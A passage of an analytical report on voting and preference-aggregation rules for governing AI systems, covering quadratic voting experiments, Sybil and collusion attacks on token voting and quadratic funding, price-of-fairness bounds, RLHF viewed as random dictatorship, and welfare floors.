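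The statistical tests are also inconclusive. In the first round, people using quadratic voting put 11 percentage points less of their tokens on additional user information, and the voting method had a significant effect on how people divided their tokens. That effect was no longer significant when the analysis included an interaction between voting method and token distribution. Among the blind participants, the voting method had no significant effect in either analysis.

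Participants found quadratic voting fairer, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. They also expected fewer surprises when everyone had equal tokens, by almost a full point. But quadratic voting lowered their ratings for participatory democracy and civil liberties by about 0.2 points each. These ratings used questions from Varieties of Democracy, a project that assesses national political systems, so it is hard to know how participants interpreted the questions when rating a vote about pictures. The researchers also tested many separate questions, so a few differences of this size could arise by chance.

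In the discussions, many first-round participants thought the picture was accurate because almost all nurses in their countries are women, while the American participants were less tolerant of it. But the two groups voted in separate rounds, so neither voting method was used to settle their disagreement, which would have been a good test of minority protection.

Other accounts of this experiment give different numbers of participants. *Inclusive.AI*, an earlier report by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, gives 183, with the same 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. Its table of token shares for the first round is identical to the one published in 2026. The University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, a web page about the project, gives 235 without a breakdown. These accounts all describe one experiment on images, so adding their numbers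 would count the same people more than once. The study of the debate video is separate.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about whether people would vote honestly. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the results, and people have little reason to manipulate a vote that may change nothing. The researchers also recruited the voters and issued their tokens, whereas a public version would be open to anyone with an email address. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that fake accounts and bots could distort such a vote, and suggest biometric or identity checks. Blockchain organisations already face this problem, with large amounts of money at risk.

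### One token, one vote

Most of these organisations give each token one vote, so a holder with 10,000 tokens has as much power as 10,000 people with one token each. As explained earlier, holding many tokens isn't the same as having a large stake in the decision. Tokens are also for sale, so anyone with enough money can buy control. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Indexed Finance in November 2023, when someone accumulated its tokens to take over its voting system and the organisation burned its own treasury in defence. Low turnout makes such attacks cheaper, and on average only about 5 per cent of the tokens in circulation are used in a vote.

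Designers who want to limit the power of large holders often propose that an account with w tokens should get √w votes. A person with 10,000 tokens then has 100 votes, while 100 people with 100 tokens apiece have 1,000 votes in total.

The usual argument for quadratic pricing doesn't apply to this rule because it assumes that voters give something up for each vote, and so buy more only when they care more. In the organisations that Bennett and colleagues studied, the system records each account's balance and voters keep their tokens. A holder who barely cares about a proposal therefore has no reason to use fewer than all of them. The square root reduces the influence of wealth but doesn't measure how strongly voters care.

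It also creates a reason to open more accounts. If a holder divides w tokens equally among n accounts, the total number of votes is

n · √(w/n) = √n · √w.

Under quadratic voting, splitting 10,000 tokens among 100 accounts raises the holder's votes from 100 to 1,000. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. One token, one vote is immune to it, because n accounts with w/n tokens each still have w votes in total. It is also essentially the only rule under which neither splitting nor merging accounts changes anyone's power. Under such a rule, the votes for a + b tokens must equal the votes for a tokens plus the votes for b tokens, which makes votes proportional to tokens.

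In the three-policy example, suppose the users choose between X and Y and each has 100 tokens in one account. The 70 supporters of X have 700 votes and the 30 supporters of Y have 300. A single supporter of Y could reverse the result by spreading their 100 tokens over 1,700 accounts, which would give that person about 412 votes. Total welfare would rise by 140, but only because the cheat happened to prefer the better policy, and the method would work equally well for someone who preferred the worse one.

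### What splitting costs

Opening an account and voting from it usually costs a small fee, and supporters of the square-root rule have argued that such fees are enough to discourage splitting. Bennett and colleagues show that they aren't. Suppose each account costs c tokens in fees. An account that holds w tokens then uses up w + c tokens of the attacker's budget and provides √w votes, so the number of votes per token spent is

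√w/(w + c).

This is highest when w = c, where it equals 1/(2√c). An attacker with a budget of a tokens can therefore get about a/(2√c) votes, which grows in proportion to the budget rather than to its square root.

With a fee of 1 token per account, an attacker with 10,000 tokens opens 5,000 accounts and gets 5,000 votes, compared with 100 from a single account. If the fee rises to 4 tokens, the attacker still gets 2,500. Higher fees reduce the number of votes per token, but votes still grow in proportion to tokens.

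Other formulas have the same weakness. If an account with some balance m gets any votes, an attacker can open as many accounts of that size as the budget allows, and their combined votes grow at least in proportion to the budget. A minimum balance doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can put the minimum in each account. Splitting gains the attacker even more votes under rules that favour small accounts more strongly than the square root does.

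To estimate the danger, Bennett and colleagues took the ten most recent completed proposals from each of five organisations as of April 2026. They recalculated the votes under different rules, assuming that every real voter kept their tokens in one account, and worked out how much an attacker would have to spend to match the votes of everyone who took part.

| Organisation | One token, one vote | Square root, with splitting | Reduction in cost |
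|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times |

For Uniswap, the same $74,900 held in a single account would provide only about 1/259 of the votes needed. Quadratic voting is meant to restrain rich holders, but it would let someone who split that sum across many accounts take over an organisation that now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to capture. Honest small holders would gain little, since they would have to split their own tokens to keep up.

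These figures apply only if the other voters don't respond to the attack. A visible attack might lead more of them to vote, and some might split their own tokens. If everyone split, votes would again be roughly proportional to holdings, minus the fees. But the attacker's advantage is so large that a moderate increase in turnout would hardly matter.

### Tying votes to people

The direct remedy is to let each person vote from only one verified account. Systems for proving that someone is a unique person include Worldcoin, which uses biometrics, BrightID, which uses people's social connections, and Gitcoin Passport, which collects evidence of identity from several sources. These systems may require people to reveal private information, and they exclude anyone who can't or won't enrol. People can also sell their credentials. Bennett and colleagues conclude that verification protects a vote only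 if buying enough credentials would cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

Charging a person more for each additional account could work in principle, but the system would have to know which accounts belong to the same person. Deposits and waiting periods don't need that information. They stop hurried attacks, but a patient attacker can prepare the accounts months in advance and get back any refundable deposit.

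Bennett and colleagues also suggest requiring a proposal to pass two votes, one under the square-root rule and one with one vote per token. An attacker who won the first cheaply would still need enormous capital to win the second. This protects against outsiders with small budgets but not against the largest holders, who can win the second vote with their tokens and the first by splitting those tokens across accounts. Also requiring approval from a minimum number of verified people would protect small holders better.

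### When some voters know more

Many decisions about an AI system depend on facts as well as on what people want, such as whether a change will make its answers more accurate, and some voters know more than others. Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas (2025), in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, show that quadratic voting can then do worse than linear voting, in which power rises in proportion to what a voter commits. They attribute this to the larger commitment that each extra quadratic vote requires, which can discourage well-informed voters from casting enough votes to convey what they know.

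The best rule depends on who has the information. Suppose four people want to pick the correct one of two options. One holds 4 tokens and knows the answer, and the other three hold 1 token each and guess by tossing a coin. If each token counts as one vote, the informed voter wins by at least 4 to 3 and the group is always right. If each person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, the informed voter has 2 votes against the others' 3, and the group is wrong only when all three guess wrong, which happens one time in eight. If instead the three small holders know the answer and the large holder guesses, the square-root rule is always right, while counting tokens is right only half the time.

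Tsoukalas and Falk (2019), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, find that token-weighted voting generally discourages truthful voting on platforms that use votes to judge quality, and that accuracy falls as token holdings become more unequal. These results give AI developers a reason to separate questions of fact from questions of value before holding a vote. Experts or tests can settle whether a change reduces errors, and users can then vote on how much they care about those errors.

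### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses square roots to divide money among shared projects. Gitcoin, a platform that funds public goods such as open-source software, is its best-known user. People contribute to the projects they like, and a sponsor adds a subsidy. If the contributions to a project are c₁, …, cₙ, its total funding is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

The subsidy for the same $100 in contributions varies greatly with the number of people who give it. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and no subsidy. If ten people give $10 each, it receives $1,000. If 100 people give $1 each, it receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

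The formula is designed to correct a familiar problem with public goods. Each contributor thinks only of their own benefit, so people give too little. Let S be the sum of the square roots. When person i gives a little more, funding rises by S/√cᵢ for each extra dollar. If an extra dollar of funding is worth bᵢ dollars to that person, they keep giving until

bᵢ · S/√cᵢ = 1, or bᵢ = √cᵢ/S.

Adding up bᵢ for all contributors gives S/S = 1. Funding therefore stops where the last dollar is worth exactly one dollar to the contributors as a group, which is the efficient amount.

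This result ignores where the subsidy comes from, and it no longer holds if the sponsor has a fixed budget and has to scale the grants down. Like quadratic voting with real money, it also underestimates what poor people would gain.

The subsidy also rewards cheating. Dividing a contribution equally among n accounts multiplies the project's funding by n, whereas doing the same in quadratic voting multiplies a person's votes by √n. Someone who sends $100 to their own project through 100 accounts receives $10,000. Verifying identities would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent collusion between real people. Ten friends could each give $10 to a project that one of them owns, receive $1,000 and share the $900 profit.

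Optimism, a blockchain network, has tried a related method in which each voter has only one account and so can't split tokens between accounts. It rewards projects that have already proved useful, and selected voters called badgeholders decide how much each one gets. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first round, in which projects received money in proportion to the sum of the square roots of the tokens that voters gave them. Voters could still trade votes, as the Colorado lawmakers could have done. If two voters with different favourites each divide their tokens equally between both projects, instead of giving them all to their own favourite, each project gets √2 times as many votes from the pair.

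Optimism switched to averages in its second round and to versions of the median in its third and fourth. Yu and colleagues show that voters can exploit these too if the calculation ignores people who gave a project nothing. If three voters give a project 10, 20 and 30 tokens, both the mean and the median are 20. If two opponents then each give it a tiny fraction of a token, the mean falls to about 12 and the median to 10. Counting people who gave nothing as zeros from the start prevents this for the mean, but the median can then be zero for any project that fewer than half the voters support.

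### When AI agents can open accounts

A simple program can carry out the attack on square-root voting without artificial intelligence, by dividing tokens among thousands of accounts and casting the same vote from each. AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person directing each step, make other kinds of vote easier to attack and weaken some of the defences.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys technical standards that let agents hold blockchain accounts, send transactions and vote. It cites a measurement in which creating one common type of programmable account cost about 18 times as much in fees as an ordinary transfer. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, even an 18-fold rise in the full cost of each account would reduce an attacker's votes per token only by a factor of √18, or about 4.2.

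The danger is greater when every new account receives its own voice credits, as on a public site that gave all users equal budgets. Each extra account then adds new credits instead of dividing old ones, so a person with n accounts can cast n times as many votes. In the choice between X and Y, one supporter of Y would need 41 extra accounts to turn a 70 to 30 defeat into a 71 to 70 victory. Giving each token one vote would prevent this, but users who own no tokens would have no say.

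Inclusive.AI asks people to discuss an issue before they vote, and thoughtful discussion used to be some evidence that a real person was behind an account. Language models can now write such discussion for thousands of accounts, each with a different invented background and opinion. They could also persuade real participants that a fringe view is widely shared. Checking how an account writes will probably become less useful, leaving developers more dependent on identity checks, which reduce privacy.

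People may reasonably want an agent to study dozens of proposals and vote on their behalf. Instead of banning agents from voting, a developer could give the budget to each verified person and make all of that person's agents share it, so opening more agents would give nobody more votes. People could still sell or lend their credentials, and agents working for different people could trade votes faster and more reliably than the people themselves.

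Sharma and colleagues point out that vote trading is easier to stop when language models simulate the voters, because whoever runs the simulation can prevent the simulated voters from making deals with one another. Users then no longer cast the votes themselves, so they must trust the person running the simulation to represent them accurately.

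## Several rules compared on the same recorded preferences

A developer with records of people's past choices can apply several rules to the same people and compare the results. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) shows how large the differences can be by giving worst-case bounds on how much total welfare the Nash product and maximin can lose compared with the largest possible total.

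### Worst-case losses

The calculation assumes that utilities are never negative and that everyone's best attainable utility is the same. The possible outcomes must also form a convex set, as they do when the decision-maker can use lotteries. With n people, the share of total welfare lost is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under the Nash product and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under maximin.

| Number of people | Nash product | Maximin |
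|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The bound for the Nash product follows from an inequality in the earlier proof about the core. If we divide each person's utility in any other outcome by their utility under the Nash product, the ratios add up to at most n. Suppose the other outcome gives one person a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. The sum is then 1 divided by that person's utility under the Nash product, so that utility must be at least 1/n. The same argument applies to each person, so everyone gets at least 1/n.

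Now suppose the largest total comes from giving k people 1 each and the rest nothing. The ratios of those k people average at most n/k, so under the Nash product they get at least k/n each on average. The other n − k people get at least 1/n each. Dividing the sum of these amounts by k shows that the Nash product secures at least

k/n + 1/k − 1/n

of the largest total. This is smallest at k = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.

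Bertsimas and colleagues describe a communications network where losses this large occur. Suppose ten links form a line, and each can carry one unit of traffic. Ten local users each need a different link, and 90 long-distance users each need all ten links at once. Maximizing total traffic gives each local user a full unit and the long-distance users nothing, for a total of 10. The Nash product gives local users 0.1 each and long-distance users 0.01 each, for a total of 1.9. Maximin gives all 100 users about 0.011 each, for a total of 1.1. Switching from the Nash product to maximin raises the worst-off users' traffic by about a tenth and cuts the local users' traffic by almost nine tenths.

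Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, found that the Nash bound is exact only when n is a perfect square. The true limit is 6.7 per cent for two people and 46.7 per cent for ten, while the figure for 100, a perfect square, is unchanged. With a million people, both rules' guarantees would be weak. But if users fall into a few equal-sized groups, with identical utilities within each group, the number of groups replaces n.

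Without lotteries, a rule can lose almost all of the total utility, even with only two people. Suppose a decision-maker can either give everything to one person, who gets a utility of 1, or split it so that each gets 0.01. The Nash product and maximin both choose the split and lose 98 per cent of the total. If the decision-maker can toss a coin to decide who gets everything, each person's expected utility is 0.5 and the total stays at 1.

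When people's best attainable utilities differ, Bertsimas and colleagues divide each person's utility by that person's best before applying maximin. Cao and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is then highest when one person has far more to gain than everyone else. Losses are much smaller in the three-policy example, where the Nash lottery loses 9 per cent of the largest total utility and maximin on the original utilities loses 30 per cent.

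### What a model delivers

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules on four sets of recorded choices. Each rule produces a different model. Because people's welfare depends on a model's parameters in a complicated way, the researchers summarise each model in a short list of numbers called its impact vector.

Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two options with known features. Let α be the list of differences between the first option's features and the second's, and let p be the probability that the model picks the first. The impact vector is

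ψ = the average of (p − ½) · α over all the choices the model will face.

It records how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ, their welfare relative to the coin toss is

θ₁ψ₁ + θ₂ψ₂ + … + θₖψₖ.

For example, suppose an assistant chooses between pairs of answers that differ by one unit each of formality and detail. The more formal answer is also more detailed in half the pairs and less detailed in the other half. The assistant picks the more formal answer 80 per cent of the time when it is more detailed and 40 per cent of the time when it is less detailed. On average, each choice then gives ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1 more units of formality and ½ × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.2 more units of detail than choosing at random would.

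Suppose the assistant has ten users. Dana values a unit of formality at 9, the other nine each value it at −1, and all ten value a unit of detail at 0.1. If a response has 0.1 units of formality and 0.2 units of detail, Dana's welfare is 9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 and each of the others gets −1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.08, for a total of 0.2. Adding up the users' weights first gives the same total, because the formality weights sum to 0 and the detail weights sum to 1, and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

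Because welfare is linear in the impact vector, and the possible impact vectors form a convex set, finding the model with the largest total is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. Adding a welfare floor for each person keeps the problem linear. Three rules give these results for the ten users:

| Rule | Extra formality | Extra detail | Dana | Each other user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
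| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| RLHF, noisy choices | −0.16 | 0.02 | −1.42 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Random dictatorship | −0.4 | 0 | −3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The sum always picks the more detailed answer, which everyone slightly prefers. Under random dictatorship, whoever is drawn ignores detail because they care more about formality. The choice goes against Dana nine times out of ten, and the total is no better than with coin tosses because the gains and losses from formality cancel out. Cases like this underlie Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare.

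### RLHF as a labeller drawn at random

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled comparisons, as in the RLHF row, gives everyone the same expected welfare as a system that picks a random labeller for each question and copies that labeller's choice, errors included. They assume that the questions have the same distribution in training and in use, and that the model answers with the probabilities it learned.

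At the minimum of the training loss, the average of

(predicted share − actual share) · α

is zero for every feature. The Borda result came from the same condition when each answer had its own reward. The model can be wrong about how people split on a particular question, but it delivers the same average amount of every feature as the labellers' own choices, and welfare depends only on those amounts.

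The error-free rewards for the three policies give the wrong win rate for every pair, but the errors cancel in each policy's average win rate. Each group therefore expects the same utility from the model as from a labeller drawn at random for each comparison.

Whoever chooses the labellers therefore also chooses who has influence. A group that supplies 5 per cent of the labels on every question has a 5 per cent chance of deciding each question. The developer can weight people's labels differently so that the model learns the average preference the utilitarian rule needs, but only if the developer knows who made each choice.

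If labellers always choose what they prefer, and each is equally likely to answer any question, RLHF becomes a random dictatorship. A random dictatorship doesn't require a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one fixed model with varied answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as a random choice among separate models, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

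### Why RLHF is strategyproof in some models

Random dictatorship is strategyproof, so RLHF is too when labellers never make errors. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that labellers can gain by lying, but they made different assumptions about what labellers can misreport and what the developer does with the reports.

Labellers who sometimes pick the answer they like less can exaggerate their preferences by doing so less often. In the ten-user example, the nine who dislike formality still pick the more formal answer about a quarter of the time. If they never picked it, each would get 0.4 instead of 0.16, and Dana's loss would grow from 1.42 to 3.6. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that labellers with noisy choices always gain by acting as though their preferences were stronger. Once labellers choose their preferred answer every time, they can't exaggerate any further, and picking the other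 answer would only hurt them.

The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues study estimate how much each labeller cares and maximise an objective based on those estimates. Under a plain sum, one of the nine could claim to value formality at −2.1 instead of −1. The reported weights would then add to −1.1 for formality and 1 for detail, so the system would always choose the less formal answer. That labeller's welfare would rise from 0.05 to 0.5, Dana would lose 4.5, and the true total would fall from 0.5 to 0.

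Whether lying helps also depends on how the developer uses the fitted reward model. Eleven members of group A could make X win under noisy RLHF partly by falsely reporting that they preferred Z to Y, because the developer then selected the policy with the highest reward. If the model only reproduces learned probabilities, the same lie moves some probability from Y to Z, which group A likes less than Y. Developers usually train a language model to favour high-reward answers, so the strategyproof result describes an idealised form of RLHF more than common practice.

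### Four sets of recorded choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's utilities from that person's own choices. In the kidney data, each person answered about 400 questions on which of two patients should get a transplant, with patients described by features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. The food data came from 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue, who each made 45 choices about where to send donations. The trolley-problem data came from Moral Machine participants who had answered between 100 and 500 questions. The language-model data covered 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, which was collected in five countries. Each answer in the language-model data was described by 15 features.

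The utilitarian rule did better than coin tosses, and the table shows how much of that gain was lost under a random dictatorship, which gave each person an equal chance of being the one who decides. The majority's lead is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

| Dataset | Welfare lost | Majority's average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
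| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

These losses are far from the worst case, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose the better answer to a question leads the other by g in total utility and by a share m of the votes. Choosing it every time gains g/2 over a coin toss, while a random dictatorship gains m · g/2. Across all questions, the share of that gain that random dictatorship keeps is the average of m, with each question weighted by g. In the kidney data this average is about 84 points, compared with 66 unweighted, because majorities were larger where more welfare was at stake. They were also seldom on the wrong side of an important question.

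In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much each mattered, so they could still disagree about a choice, for instance when one patient had waited longer and the other would gain more years of life. In the trolley and language-model data, many people disagreed about whether a feature was good at all.

Among the 2,387 annotators, the utilitarian rule, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Under the utilitarian rule, these were people who disagreed with the weighted average on the questions that mattered most to them. When choices were nearly error-free, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the utilitarian rule or RLHF on all four datasets. Unlike the utilitarian rule, which gives the losing side no influence, random dictatorship gives minority views some influence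 on every question.

The estimated utilities correctly predicted 88 per cent of held-out choices in the kidney data, 80 per cent for food and 75 per cent for language-model answers, but only 60 per cent for trolley problems. The trolley predictions were also so overconfident that giving every option a 50 per cent chance would have scored better on the standard measure. The comparison of rules is therefore least reliable on the trolley data.

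### Welfare floors as extra weight

Wojtowicz and colleagues then maximised total welfare while requiring every annotator's welfare to stay above a floor. They prove that this is the same as maximising a weighted sum in which only the annotators held up by the floor get extra weight.

The three-policy example shows how large the extra weight is. Without a floor, the operator chooses Y. A floor of 2 requires a lottery, and the one with the highest total gives Y and Z equal chances. Moving all the probability from Y to Z would raise each member of group C by 4 and lower the total by 170, so each unit of the floor lowers the total by 42.5. Maximizing an equal-weight sum never leads to this lottery, but maximizing a weighted sum allows it if each member of group C counts 5.25 times as much as anyone else, because Y and Z then tie at 570. The extra weight of 4.25 for each of the group's ten members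 adds up to the same 42.5.

Raising the floor to 4 leaves only Z, the maximin policy. In general, maximin is the limiting case in which the floor is the highest level that a single policy can guarantee everyone. If several policies reach that level, the weighted sum picks the one with the highest total, which avoids the waste that plain maximin allows.

In the language-model data, a floor removed the worst results but lowered average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot this loss without stating it as a percentage. Their theorem shows that each further rise in the floor lowers average welfare by at least as much as the previous rise of the same size. A developer can therefore expect the first improvements for the worst-off people to reduce average welfare the least.

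Another possible floor guarantees everyone at least what a random dictatorship would give them. In the three-policy example, only the random dictatorship's own lottery meets this floor, so the total stays at 469. A different floor limits each person's loss to a fixed percentage of the most they could gain from any model, which is easier to apply when people's utilities are on different scales.

### Why a few people account for most of the cost

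Guaranteeing a welfare floor to people who would be above it anyway takes nothing from others. When Wojtowicz and colleagues let each annotator lose at most 5 per cent of their best attainable welfare, almost all the effects that annotators' participation had on one another came from a small group near that limit. Removing any member of this group from the data would loosen the constraint and benefit the other annotators.

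The three-policy example has the same pattern. If the floor is 4, removing group C would let the operator switch from Z to Y, and the other 90 users would gain 210 in total. Group C has done nothing wrong, and the others lose out only because the policy that suits the majority gives group C nothing. This could be described equally well as an effect that group C imposes on the others, as the economic term "externality" suggests, or as one that the others impose on group C.

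Estimation error may explain why protecting some people seems to greatly reduce others' welfare. The researchers split each person's choices into two random halves and used each half separately to estimate how much each person's participation affected every other person. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 in the kidney data but only 0.39 in the language-model data and 0.08 in the trolley data. A developer who sets a floor from a few dozen choices per person could lower everyone's welfare to protect someone whose unusual preferences are partly noise.

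Floors also reward users for lying about their preferences. Suppose the operator guarantees every user an expected utility of 2, and one member of group A falsely reports 0 for Y and Z. The operator must then give X a probability of at least a third. The liar's true expected utility rises from 4.5 to about 4.9, and the total falls from 485 to 452.5.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose two ways to limit the losses. The first caps how much accommodating any one person may reduce everyone else's total welfare. The second allows personal losses that are small compared with the gain in average welfare. Moving from Z to Y takes 4 units from each member of group C and raises average welfare by 1.7. The second rule would permit this move only if people should care about average welfare at least 2.35 times as much as about their own.

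### Sum, product and minimum in a health programme

In 2024, Verma and colleagues ran a smaller test that included the product rule. They applied their tool for rationing health workers' time to data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. In their simulation, health workers could call 210 of 2,100 women each week for 12 weeks to encourage them to listen. Each request named two groups to prioritise, and the tool chose among 20 reward functions by the sum, product or minimum of each one's scores.

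The table shows how much results changed from the default policy, first for the two groups added together and then for the group that did worse.

| Selection method | Both groups, ARMMAN data | Worse-served group | Both groups, synthetic data | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +21.5% | +2.2% | +28.9% | −2.3% |
| Product | +20.6% | +2.1% | +28.3% | −4.1% |
| Minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% | +16.4% | −1.2% |
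| Language model's own choice | +6.2% | −5.3% | +3.9% | −7.8% |

The minimum lost nearly half the combined gain without clearly helping the worse-served group. One reason is that each rule optimised estimated scores, which differed from the final measure. The groups in the table contain only people with the most extreme value of a feature, such as the lowest income bracket. When the researchers widened the groups to include the two most extreme values, the worse-served group in the ARMMAN data was 1.5 percentage points better off under the minimum than under the sum. The product gave similar results to the sum throughout.

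Verma and colleagues also prove that errors in the scores have a limited effect under all three rules. If every score is within a factor of 0.9 of the truth in either direction, the chosen function achieves at least 81 per cent of the best possible value of the rule's own objective. In the test, they simulated the effects of the phone calls, even in the version that used data from real women.

### Quadratic voting and the Nash product

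Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test quadratic voting or the Nash product on the four datasets. They measured gains over a coin toss, and the Nash product would need a worse baseline than that. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, any gain over coin tosses for one is an equal loss for the other, so the product of their gains is zero at best.

Quadratic voting needs information that these records lack, because nobody had to give up influence on one question to gain it on another. A simulation could assume that people vote in proportion to their stakes and scale each person's votes to fit the same budget. For the ten users, the scaling would remove most of the difference in strength between Dana's preferences and the others'. The less formal answer would win every time, Dana would lose 4.5, and the total would be no better than with coin tosses. The Nash product, with coin tosses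 as its baseline, would produce the same result as the sum in that example and give everyone 0.05. Neither result shows how the rules would perform on the preferences of the 2,387 annotators.
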